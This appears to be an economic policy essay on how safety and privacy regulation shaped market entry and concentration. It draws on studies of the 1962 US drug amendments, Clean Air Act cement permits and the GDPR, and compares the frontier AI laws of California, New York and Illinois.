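A 1938 law required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The agency had at most 180 days to block the drug, and it did not judge whether the drug worked.

Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959. Witnesses said that companies were patenting minor variants of existing drugs and using exaggerated claims to sell them at high prices. Doctors had little reason to be skeptical, because they did not pay for what they prescribed. Kefauver wanted the FDA to check the claims, partly so that companies would have to compete more on price.

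His proposal might have gone nowhere without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the law hardly regulated. The scare helped the Kefauver-Harris Amendments through Congress in 1962. They made four main changes:

- A company had to prove that a new drug was effective for its claimed uses, as well as safe.
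- The FDA no longer had a deadline, so a drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it.
- A company had to submit its plans for tests on people, and the FDA could change or stop the tests.
- Advertising could mention only the effects that the company had proved to the FDA, and had to include side effects.

### Peltzman's tally

The best-known attempt to measure the results is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

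Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments by fitting an equation to data from 1948 to 1962. The equation predicts more new drugs if prescription sales and spending on doctors were high about two years earlier, and fewer if many drugs are already available. It predicts 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than actually appeared. Peltzman blamed the amendments for the whole difference.

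Losing 25 drugs a year would not matter if they were all useless, so he also estimated what new drugs were worth to buyers. Just before the amendments, new drugs cost about 1.20 times as much as older drugs of the same type and made up 12.6% of prescriptions for that type. Peltzman's demand curve implies that buyers would have given them up entirely at 1.87 times the older price. The buyers' gain is the triangle between the demand curve and the price:

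½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.126 ≈ 0.042

The types of drug with new entrants had sales of about $1.2 billion a year at 1970 levels, so the gain is about $52 million a year. The same calculation for the years after 1962 gives $10 million. The $42 million difference covers only the drugs introduced in a single year, but patients go on using a drug for a long time. If the $42 million recurs every year, then at Peltzman's discount rate of 10%, each year of the amendments costs buyers $420 million.

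This figure depends on the assumption that buyers knew what they were getting. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, doctors should have lost interest in the new drugs as they gained experience with them. They mostly didn't, since the drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman estimated that initial over-optimism wasted only $0.4 million in a drug's first year.

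A doctor who sees a few dozen patients with a complaint may never find out whether a drug works, which is why researchers run controlled trials. A steady market share is therefore weak evidence that a drug is effective. Peltzman partly answered this objection by using expert judgments from the American Medical Association's drug guide. He deliberately read the guide harshly, counting every drug that might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. He found 16 such drugs among 80 from 1960 to 1962, and 9 among 94 from 1964 to 1970. The 16 earlier drugs lost about 13% of their market share each year, so doctors did learn something from experience.

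His final tally, in 1970 dollars, was roughly this:

| Effect on buyers | Value per year |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer useful new drugs | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Less money wasted on poor drugs, on the harsh reading of the guide | +$56 million |
| Weaker price competition | −$50 million |

Peltzman compared the net effect to a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescription drugs.

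### How much of the decline came from the amendments

The number of new drugs was already falling when Congress acted, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 in 1962. Peltzman attributes this fall to changes in demand, and his equation predicts that without the law the number would have recovered to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s. That prediction is the weakest part of his argument, because the equation has four coefficients estimated from only 15 years of data. If companies had kept introducing 27 drugs a year without the law, the shortfall would have been 11 a year, less than half his figure.

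Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that Peltzman attributed to regulation everything his equation failed to explain. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better toxicology may have led them to run more tests whether or not the law required them. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that their fear would have reduced the number of new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

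A comparison with Britain helps separate these causes, because a shortage of discoveries or a general fear of new drugs would have affected both countries. Peltzman reports that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Grabowski and Vernon (1977), in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, summarize a study of research spending which found that the cost of developing a new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. They estimated that American regulation alone had roughly doubled the cost. Peltzman had also estimated a doubling, by extending the earlier trend in American costs. The amendments probably caused a large part of the decline, but not all of it.

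The FDA at first replied that the missing drugs were no loss. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues note that most academic lists of important drugs show a decline, as does the FDA's own earlier ranking. On Peltzman's harsh reading of the medical guide, about 20% of new drugs were poor before the amendments and 10% afterwards. If those rates apply to the 41 drugs a year he predicted and the 16 that actually appeared, the amendments kept out about 7 poor drugs and 18 useful ones a year.

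These figures leave out new combinations of existing ingredients and copies under new brand names, which fell from 298 a year to 94. The medical guide was much more critical of the combinations, so the amendments may have saved patients more money on those. Peltzman could not measure the value of these products reliably and counted their loss as zero.

### Small and large drug companies

A higher cost per drug should hurt small companies most. Grabowski and Vernon's figures fit this, although the change was slow. In the table, a company's share of innovation is its share of what new drugs earned in their first three years.

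| Period | New drugs | Companies with at least one | Four largest companies' share of innovation | Four largest companies' share of all drug sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1957–61 | 233 | 51 | 24.0% | 26.5% |
| 1962–66 | 93 | 34 | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| 1967–71 | 76 | 23 | 48.7% | 26.1% |

Fewer companies would have had a new drug in any case, because there were only a third as many. But the drop in new drugs does not explain why the four largest companies' share of innovation doubled.

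Many large companies could also get around the delay because they operated abroad, where they could test and sell a drug while the FDA was still considering it. Fifteen large American companies ran nearly all their first human tests in the United States before 1966. By 1974 they ran about half of them in other countries. A company with no foreign business could license its drug to a foreign seller, but would give up part of the income.

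Lacy Glenn Thomas, who had worked with Grabowski and Vernon, later measured how the FDA's rules affected companies of different sizes. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), he ranked American companies by research spending and used British trends in research productivity to isolate the rules' effect. He found that the rules devastated research productivity at smaller companies and reduced it only moderately at the largest. The largest companies apparently benefited overall, because they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this pattern.

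Thomas's result is hard to see in Grabowski and Vernon's table, where the four largest companies' share of total sales hardly changes. This may be because the table stops in 1971. Most drugs on sale then dated from before the amendments, so a shortage of new competitors would have taken years to affect total sales.

The gain to large companies doesn't show that they captured the FDA or wrote the law, which grew out of hearings hostile to them. Peltzman also found it hard to explain the amendments as a disguised cartel. A regulator may favor established companies simply because it knows them and has reason to trust their data.

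### Cheaper entry for generic drugs

In 1984 Congress removed one of the barriers that the 1962 amendments had created, without relaxing the safety standard. The barrier affected generic drugs, which are copies of branded drugs, usually sold after the patent has expired. A company that wanted to copy a newer drug often had to prove again that it was safe and effective, as the original maker already had. Few companies would pay for clinical trials to sell a cheap copy.

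The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, let generic companies rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the original drug was safe and effective. They have to show that their copy has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original, and that it reaches the bloodstream at the same rate and to the same extent. A small study of healthy volunteers is usually enough to test absorption. The FDA still reviews each application and holds generic factories to the same standards as brand-name ones.

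In return, the law gives makers of branded drugs up to five more years on some patents, to make up for time lost to testing and review, and it delays generic applications for drugs with a new active ingredient.

Generics filled about one in five American prescriptions in 1984 and now fill about nine in ten. The law contributed to this rise, but so did state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics and insurers that pushed patients towards them. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that more generic companies entered and prices fell after the government eased its requirements in 2017. It also finds that cheaper entry for generics discourages innovation, but that buyers gain more from the added competition than they lose.

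The Hatch-Waxman Act eliminated duplicate tests, so it did little for small companies with new drugs of their own, the group Thomas found had suffered most. A similar AI rule could let companies that adapt an existing model rely on the original developer's safety tests and test only what they changed, though it may be hard to show that changing one part of a model hasn't affected the rest of its behavior.

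### Measuring the cost of entry in the cement industry

Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete, is heavy and cheap, so most plants sell it within about 200 miles. A typical American regional market has only four producers, so one more competitor can noticeably affect the price.

Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied how the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act affected these markets. Every plant had to get an operating permit and monitor its emissions, which the industry expected to cost $5 million to $10 million. A new plant also needed a detailed environmental review, which cost roughly another $5 million to $10 million. The amendments called for new emission limits too, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 12 years to finalize them. That delay was useful to Ryan because the cost of entering the industry could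 change while the cost of making cement stayed the same.

He used data on plants and prices from 1980 to 1999 and worked in three stages:

1. He estimated how much cement buyers want at each price and what it costs to produce. A 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 3%. Production costs showed no clear change after 1990.
2. He inferred the cost of entry from companies' decisions. If a new plant would earn $100 million more than it cost to build, and companies took only one such opportunity in twenty, then other obstacles must have been worth more than $100 million in the remaining nineteen cases. Ryan made this inference separately for the years before and after the amendments.
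3. He simulated a typical market for 200 years, once with the higher entry cost and once with the old one.

Companies opened 15 plants in the years before 1990 and only 4 in the years after. Ryan concluded that the average cost of entry, excluding the cost of building capacity, had risen 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. These averages include companies that would never enter. Those that do have unusually low entry costs, and the chance that a company's entry cost would be below $50 million fell from 9.6% to 3.8%.

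The increase of about $40 million is at least four times what the industry said the new review would cost. Delay and uncertainty about future emission limits could account for the gap. Something unrelated to the law could also explain it, since Ryan had no unaffected plants for comparison and only four entries after 1990. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation because it should have driven plants out of business, but exits fell from 51 before 1990 to 6 afterwards.

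In the main simulation, the market starts with two producers, and two others may enter.

| Typical market over 200 years | Old entry cost | Higher entry cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years with four producers | 132 | 78 |
| Years with three producers | 61 | 98 |
| Years with two producers | 9 | 23 |
| Average price per ton | $66.82 | $68.36 |
| Average yearly output (thousand tons) | 3,123 | 3,002 |

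Prices rise by only about 2%, but buyers pay the higher price on every ton. In present value, buyers lose about $63 million per regional market and producers gain about half of that, leaving a net loss of $30 million. Ryan multiplied this by 27 markets to get a national loss of at least $810 million. His upper figure, $3.2 billion, comes from a simulation that starts with no producers, and he says it makes little sense for the whole country. The lower figure is also uncertain, with a standard error of $486 million.

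The $810 million is close to the loss Bork would count. The same simulation gives a loss of about $1.7 billion by the courts' standard, which leaves out the producers' gains.

### Why existing plants give the wrong answer

The EPA had estimated that certification would cost no more than $5 million a plant. An analyst who looked only at existing plants would conclude that the amendments cost plant owners money but had little effect on buyers, because the cost of making a ton of cement had not changed.

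Ryan's simulation shows the opposite for the largest incumbent, whose profits rise by $33 million over time because fewer competitors enter. Even if its permit cost $10 million, it would be $23 million better off. The losers are companies that pay more to enter or decide not to enter, and a survey of existing plants would miss them. A survey of AI developers' compliance spending would have the same problem.

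### The four questions applied to both laws

In both industries, companies had to pay before the new drug or plant earned any revenue. Even the largest drug companies had to pay again for each new product, while a cement company with an established plant could avoid the cost of the new review by not building another. An exemption for small companies might have helped in drugs, but it would have been nearly useless in cement, where almost any new plant is a large investment.

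The evidence that competition fell differs between the two cases. In drugs, economists observed fewer new products and fewer companies introducing them, but the effect on prices is doubtful. Price growth slowed after 1962, although Peltzman's yearly figures implied that 20 fewer new drugs a year would raise annual price growth by 2.5 percentage points. He then compared different types of drug and found an effect of only 0.1 points, using an equation that explained less than 4% of the variation. The $50 million in his tally is based on that equation. In cement, the drop in new plants was observed, but the higher price comes from the simulation. Ryan also assumed that demand would not grow, although growth might have attracted more entrants.

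Neither law clearly protected worse companies from better ones. Before the drug amendments, the four largest companies produced innovation roughly in proportion to their share of sales, so they had no obvious advantage over smaller ones. Their later lead may have been real, but if so, it was partly in getting drugs through an expensive approval process. In cement, Ryan found that new plants produced no more per unit of capacity than the average plant. The harm in his simulation comes from higher prices and lower output. He did not compare the plants' fuel use or pollution, and the plants that nobody built might have been better on both.

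Neither study settles whether the harm prevented was worth the cost. Peltzman leaves drug safety out of his article, except to remark that his separate work on unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the amendments look worse. On his figures, the amendments would have to prevent harm worth about $300 million to $400 million a year to break even. Market data can't show whether they did, because what buyers pay for existing drugs does not reveal the value of avoiding another thalidomide, whose worst effects fell on children rather than on the buyers.

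Ryan acknowledges leaving out the benefits of cleaner air. *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry* describes cement plants as a major source of soot-like particles and mercury, and as the source of about 5% of human carbon dioxide emissions. But the amendments had done little to clean up existing kilns. As of 2009, Ryan knew of no company that had changed how it made cement because of them.

Any early benefit therefore came largely from making less cement. Ryan's net loss of $30 million per market equals about $3 million a year at his discount rate, and output falls by about 108,000 tons a year. The lower output would offset the loss if each ton did roughly $28 of harm to outsiders, a little over 40% of its price. The harm would have to be greater if imports replaced some of the missing cement, because some of the pollution would then move abroad. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2012) study this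 problem for carbon dioxide in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, and one policy they consider is a border charge on the emissions from imported cement.

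## The European data protection law and online markets

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 25, 2018. It covers nearly every organization that handles personal data about people in the EU, whatever its size. Because these include software companies, the GDPR is a closer comparison for AI rules than drug approval or cement permits. Several teams of economists have measured how competition changed after it took effect.

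### Why a privacy law might favor large firms

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about an identifiable person. It includes the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites store in visitors' browsers. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) lists the main duties. A firm needs a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent. It has to secure the data, keep records of what it does with them, report breaches, and respond when people ask it to correct, move or delete their data. Some firms also have to appoint a data protection officer and assess risky projects in advance. The maximum fine is 4% of a firm's worldwide yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

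Part of this cost is the same for a small firm as for a large one. Consent may also be easier to get for a company that people have heard of. The law also affects firms through their business customers. A website that passes its visitors' data to twenty suppliers takes on some legal risk with each. The simplest way to reduce that risk is to drop a few suppliers, and the site will probably keep those that earn it the most money or seem most likely to comply.

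### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of how far a few firms dominate a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, while a market with 100 firms of equal size scores 100.

Suppose three suppliers serve websites, and a new law leads the sites to cancel some of their contracts:

| Supplier | Contracts before | Share squared | Contracts after | Share squared |
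| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 50² = 2,500 | 48 | 60² = 3,600 |
| B | 30 | 30² = 900 | 20 | 25² = 625 |
| C | 20 | 20² = 400 | 12 | 15² = 225 |
| Total | 100 | 3,800 | 80 | 4,450 |

All three suppliers lose business, but the index rises because the largest supplier loses the smallest proportion of its contracts. If each had lost a fifth of its contracts, the index would have stayed at 3,800.

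### Websites and their suppliers

Websites rely on outside companies for tasks such as selling advertising space, counting visitors and playing videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which of these companies more than 27,000 websites used. They chose the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. They loaded each homepage through a connection that made them look like a visitor in France. They did this 14 times, starting two days before the law applied and ending in December 2018.

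| | Just before | One week after | End of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers per site | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising suppliers per site | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, advertising suppliers | 348 | 436 | 367 |

The number of suppliers fell by 15% in the first week, and concentration rose by 17%. About three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so the law is almost certainly the cause. The overall concentration index is low because it pools suppliers of every kind. In audience measurement alone, the index rose from 4,116 to 4,355, and American antitrust agencies then regarded any market above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

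Google gained the most. Its share of all links between websites and suppliers grew from 28.8% to 31.9%, while Facebook's grew from 3.4% to 3.6%. Concentration fell slightly among the remaining suppliers. But Google, like supplier A in the example, also lost customers. The share of sites using its audience measurement service, Google Analytics, fell from 78% to 72%.

Concentration rose by 25 points both among the roughly one in seven sites that used a known consent tool and among the rest, so the theory that well-known brands get consent more easily doesn't explain the increase. Websites, rather than their visitors, chose which companies to keep. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

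Johnson and colleagues can't tell whether these sites kept Google because its advertising earned them more or because it seemed legally safer. A site that has to drop some suppliers and keeps the most profitable one is rewarding efficiency, much as Bork wanted. But if it keeps Google because a small competitor can't prove that it complies, the law has given Google an advantage that has little to do with its product.

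One weakness of the study is that it has only one scan from before the law. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites for twelve months before the law applied and six months after in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*. They also found that websites, including those the law did not cover, cut back substantially on suppliers. An earlier version, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, reports that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share. Their data show what an American visitor would see, so they capture the law's effect only where websites changed how they treated all visitors.

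By the end of 2018, the overall figures in Johnson and colleagues' study had returned to their starting levels. Only advertising, which regulators had criticized most, still had clearly fewer suppliers per site, and it was 6% more concentrated than before in a comparison of the same sites. The recovery is hard to interpret. Peukert and colleagues found that the use of suppliers had grown by 6% in the year before the law, so without the law the average might have reached about 15 per site. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying about the law, and the effect might have lasted longer if it had been enforced.

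Evidence from mobile apps also suggests little lasting change. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig et al., 2021) compared the companies that tracked app users in 2017 and 2020. On the 10,000-point scale, its index rose from 1,120 to 1,150 when every app counted equally and fell from 710 to 670 when popular apps counted more.

Consent did reduce the amount of data firms could collect. In *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) used records from an online travel intermediary, which could observe 12.5% fewer visitors once they had to opt in. It could track the remaining visitors for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers on average, which made up for part of the loss. The visitors it could no longer observe may still have been customers. In a policy brief, Goldberg, who also worked on the website study, points out that if only the recording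 of users changed, the law was giving people privacy, as intended.

### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied entry directly by tracking 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the 2.8 million apps in the store at the end of 2017 were gone a year later, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%.

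The apps that left had few users, with a combined market share of about 3%. The apps that nobody launched could matter much more, but their value is harder to measure because they never existed. The estimate has three steps:

1. Janßen and colleagues compared apps launched in different quarters once they had reached the same age. Apps from after the law were 47.2% fewer and had 45.3% less use in total, relative to the number of Android users. If developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, the law should have removed mostly failures, and use would have fallen much less. The missing apps would apparently have been about as popular, on average, as the ones that appeared.
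2. They estimated how easily one app replaces another, on a scale where 1 means that all apps are perfect substitutes. The result was 0.36.
3. They took the apps available in the second quarter of 2017, removed 47.2% of them at random, and calculated how much worse off users would be.

In their model, the benefit to users is roughly proportional to the number of apps raised to the power of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If 52.8% of the apps remain, users keep about 0.528^0.64 ≈ 0.66 of the benefit. The full calculation gives a loss of 32%. This long-run figure applies only once the apps from before the law have disappeared.

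The loss is smaller if developers can partly predict success. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, somewhat less than the fall in new apps overall, which suggests that developers had some idea which apps would succeed. With that adjustment, the loss is 17.5%. It would be about 13% if success were unpredictable but apps were much closer substitutes, at 0.75 on the scale.

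Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated for newer versions of Android. On one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the law applied, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no similar drop.

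This is a strong objection to the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps. It is a weaker objection to the estimate of users' losses, which depends on new apps. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. But the decline in new apps began in both stores in the second half of 2017. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the market may have been nearing saturation. Without an unaffected group of apps for comparison, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

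Another reply is that some of the lost apps should have left the market. Within a quarter of the law taking effect, 30% of apps that asked for access to sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, had left, compared with 16% of other apps. The 32% loss also leaves out any gain in privacy. Janßen and colleagues estimate the loss at $28.74 per user per year. For comparison, they use two earlier studies to estimate that having the average app ask for slightly less sensitive information is worth between $1.13 and $11.25.

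The gap is smaller if success is partly predictable, because a 17.5% loss comes to only about $16 by the same method. Janßen and colleagues also have little confidence in their dollar figures. A count of permissions misses other benefits the law gave people, such as better security and the right to have their data deleted.

### Costs for small and large firms

Demirer and colleagues compared costs by firm size, using monthly records from a large cloud computing provider for about 37,000 firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared firms that used only European data centers with similar firms that used only American ones. Two years after the law began to apply, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

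Demirer and colleagues then estimated how much the cost of data would have had to rise to explain this shift away from it. In the latest version of their study, from February 2026, the average increase is 22%. It is 29% for the fifth of firms with the fewest employees and about 14% for the fifth with the most.

Most firms spend little on data, so the effect on their total costs is much smaller. For software firms, the combined cost of data and computing rose by 5.3%. These inputs make up about 11.8% of a software firm's costs, so its total costs rose by about 0.6%. Manufacturers' total costs rose by 0.08%. The gap between small and large software firms would then be only about a third of a percent of total costs, too little to drive many firms out of business.

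But the study covers only costs that vary with the amount of data. It leaves out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, where small firms should be at the greatest disadvantage. In surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite, compliance costs range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms to $70 million for large ones. The lower figure can't be typical, because if each of the 20 million firms under the law had paid it, the total would have been $34 trillion, more than the EU economy produces in a year.

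### Applying the four questions to the GDPR

The law cost small firms more relative to their size, although the best measurement of the difference is incomplete. Small web suppliers also lost business because their customers faced legal risk, a loss that would not have appeared in any survey of the suppliers' own compliance spending.

Competition among web suppliers weakened for a few months, and for longer in advertising. Neither website study observed prices, so nobody has shown that this let Google charge more. Google's and Facebook's revenues did grow faster than the European digital advertising market in 2018, according to press reports that Johnson and colleagues cite. In apps, the evidence shows a fall in new products but not a gain for any particular company.

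The app study comes closest to answering whether the protected firms were less efficient. If an app's success really is unpredictable, the apps that never appeared were no worse than the ones that did, so the law did not just remove weak products. The question remains open for web suppliers, because websites may have dropped the suppliers they valued least.

It is even less certain whether the gain in privacy was worth these losses. Decarolis and Firullo review the evidence and find that the law has made firms more transparent but has only partly benefited users, because they tire of consent requests and struggle to use their rights. Higher concentration may be good for privacy. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) points out that when two tracking companies merge, concentration rises but fewer companies can follow a given person. Opting out may also have reduced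 other people's privacy, since in the travel data it made those who stayed easier to predict.

### What carries over to AI developers

The difference in cost between small and large firms is the least useful result for AI, because the GDPR applies to restaurants and manufacturers as well as Google, while the frontier AI laws mostly exempt small developers.

The result on apps depends on low entry costs. When a product costs little to launch and nobody knows which products will succeed, a modest added cost can keep many good ones from being launched. These conditions apply much more to small firms that adapt existing AI models than to companies that train frontier models.

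After the GDPR took effect, websites with few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risks as large a fine as one with many but earns less from them. If a jurisdiction set fines for AI developers the same way, a developer with few customers there would have a similar reason to stay out.

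An exemption for small developers also wouldn't stop their customers from favoring large suppliers, as the websites did. If a hospital is liable for harm caused by the AI system it buys, it may prefer a large developer that has published safety tests and can afford a lawsuit, so an exempt small developer could still lose the sale.

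## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier models. All three put their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they should burden small developers much less than the GDPR did. They derive from a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

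### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. No model available in August 2024 was that large, according to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

The bill's text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have given developers these main duties:

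- Before training a covered model, they had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol.
- Before releasing it, they had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
- Every year from 2026, they had to hire an independent auditor, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance.
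- They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

For a violation that caused harm or imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

Few start-ups can spend $100 million on one training run, so the bill's more serious risk to small firms was indirect. The bill required a developer to take reasonable care that modified versions of its model did not cause critical harm, including versions modified by other people, unless those people used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent over $10 million. Meta, which at the time published the parameters of its best models, could not control what others did with them. If the bill had persuaded Meta to stop publishing, start-ups that built on those models would have lost a free input, even though the bill did not apply to them. The shutdown duty was less of a problem for open-weight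 models because it covered only the copies the developer controlled.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic uses, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention start-ups, and his concern that the bill left out small developers differs from that of critics in Bork's tradition, who worry that safety rules fall too heavily on them.

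### What the three laws require

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose recommendations led to SB 53. He signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the amended final version in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028.

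All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including computation used for later modifications. Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, with facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also tell the state about serious safety incidents.

The laws add further duties for a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of companies under the same control, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release a model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The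 incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments in the report on each model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The main differences appear in a comparison by a law firm, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026):

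| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

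The deadline is 24 hours in all three states if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires a particular test. A company can also publish the required facts in the technical documentation it already releases with a model.

The audit is the largest addition in Illinois. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to see unredacted documents and judge whether the company substantially complied with the law, including its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

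### How the thresholds changed between drafts

Lawmakers repeatedly narrowed the group of companies with the main duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million, according to the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). New York's final amendment copied that figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, writes in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) that an early draft of the New York law instead covered models that cost $100 million or more to train.

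| Version | Who has the main duties | Independent audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training cost | From 2026 |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | None |
| SB 53, committee changes | The same, if revenue is above $100 million | From 2030 |
| SB 53, final | The same, if revenue is above $500 million | None |
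| RAISE, June 2025 | Developers of models above a compute threshold and $100 million in training cost | Yes |
| RAISE, final | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, if revenue is above $500 million | None |
| SB 315, final | The same as RAISE | From 2028 |

The fines in New York shrank too. Rinehart describes a draft that set them at 5% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A later version capped them at $10 million and $30 million, and the final law capped them at $1 million and $3 million. The switch from a percentage to a fixed cap saves the most money for the developers of the largest models. A first fine on a $1 billion training run would have been $50 million under the draft, but the final law limits it to $1 million regardless of the run's cost.

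The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law applies to perhaps a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company below $500 million that trains a frontier model still has to publish the short report and disclose incidents, although Akerman describes everyone outside the dozen as exempt.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of whether a company can afford to comply with a rule. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold almost nothing avoids the heavier duties, while a retailer with $600 million in sales would face them if it trained one frontier model.

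### Who supported and opposed the bills

OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, according to Matt Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. So did Google, Meta and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which presented it as a threat to start-ups and open-weight models. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

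SB 53 divided the industry less. It passed the California Senate 37 to 0, and Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom signed it. According to the committee's analysis, two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright. Several technology associations and the state's chamber of commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

Much of the criticism in New York concerned small firms and open-weight models. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, warned in *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses away* that the law would deter open-source work in the state. BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique of the text before the final amendment, argued that early-stage companies might need compliance systems designed for large enterprises. The law's $500 million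 revenue threshold addresses most of that complaint. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

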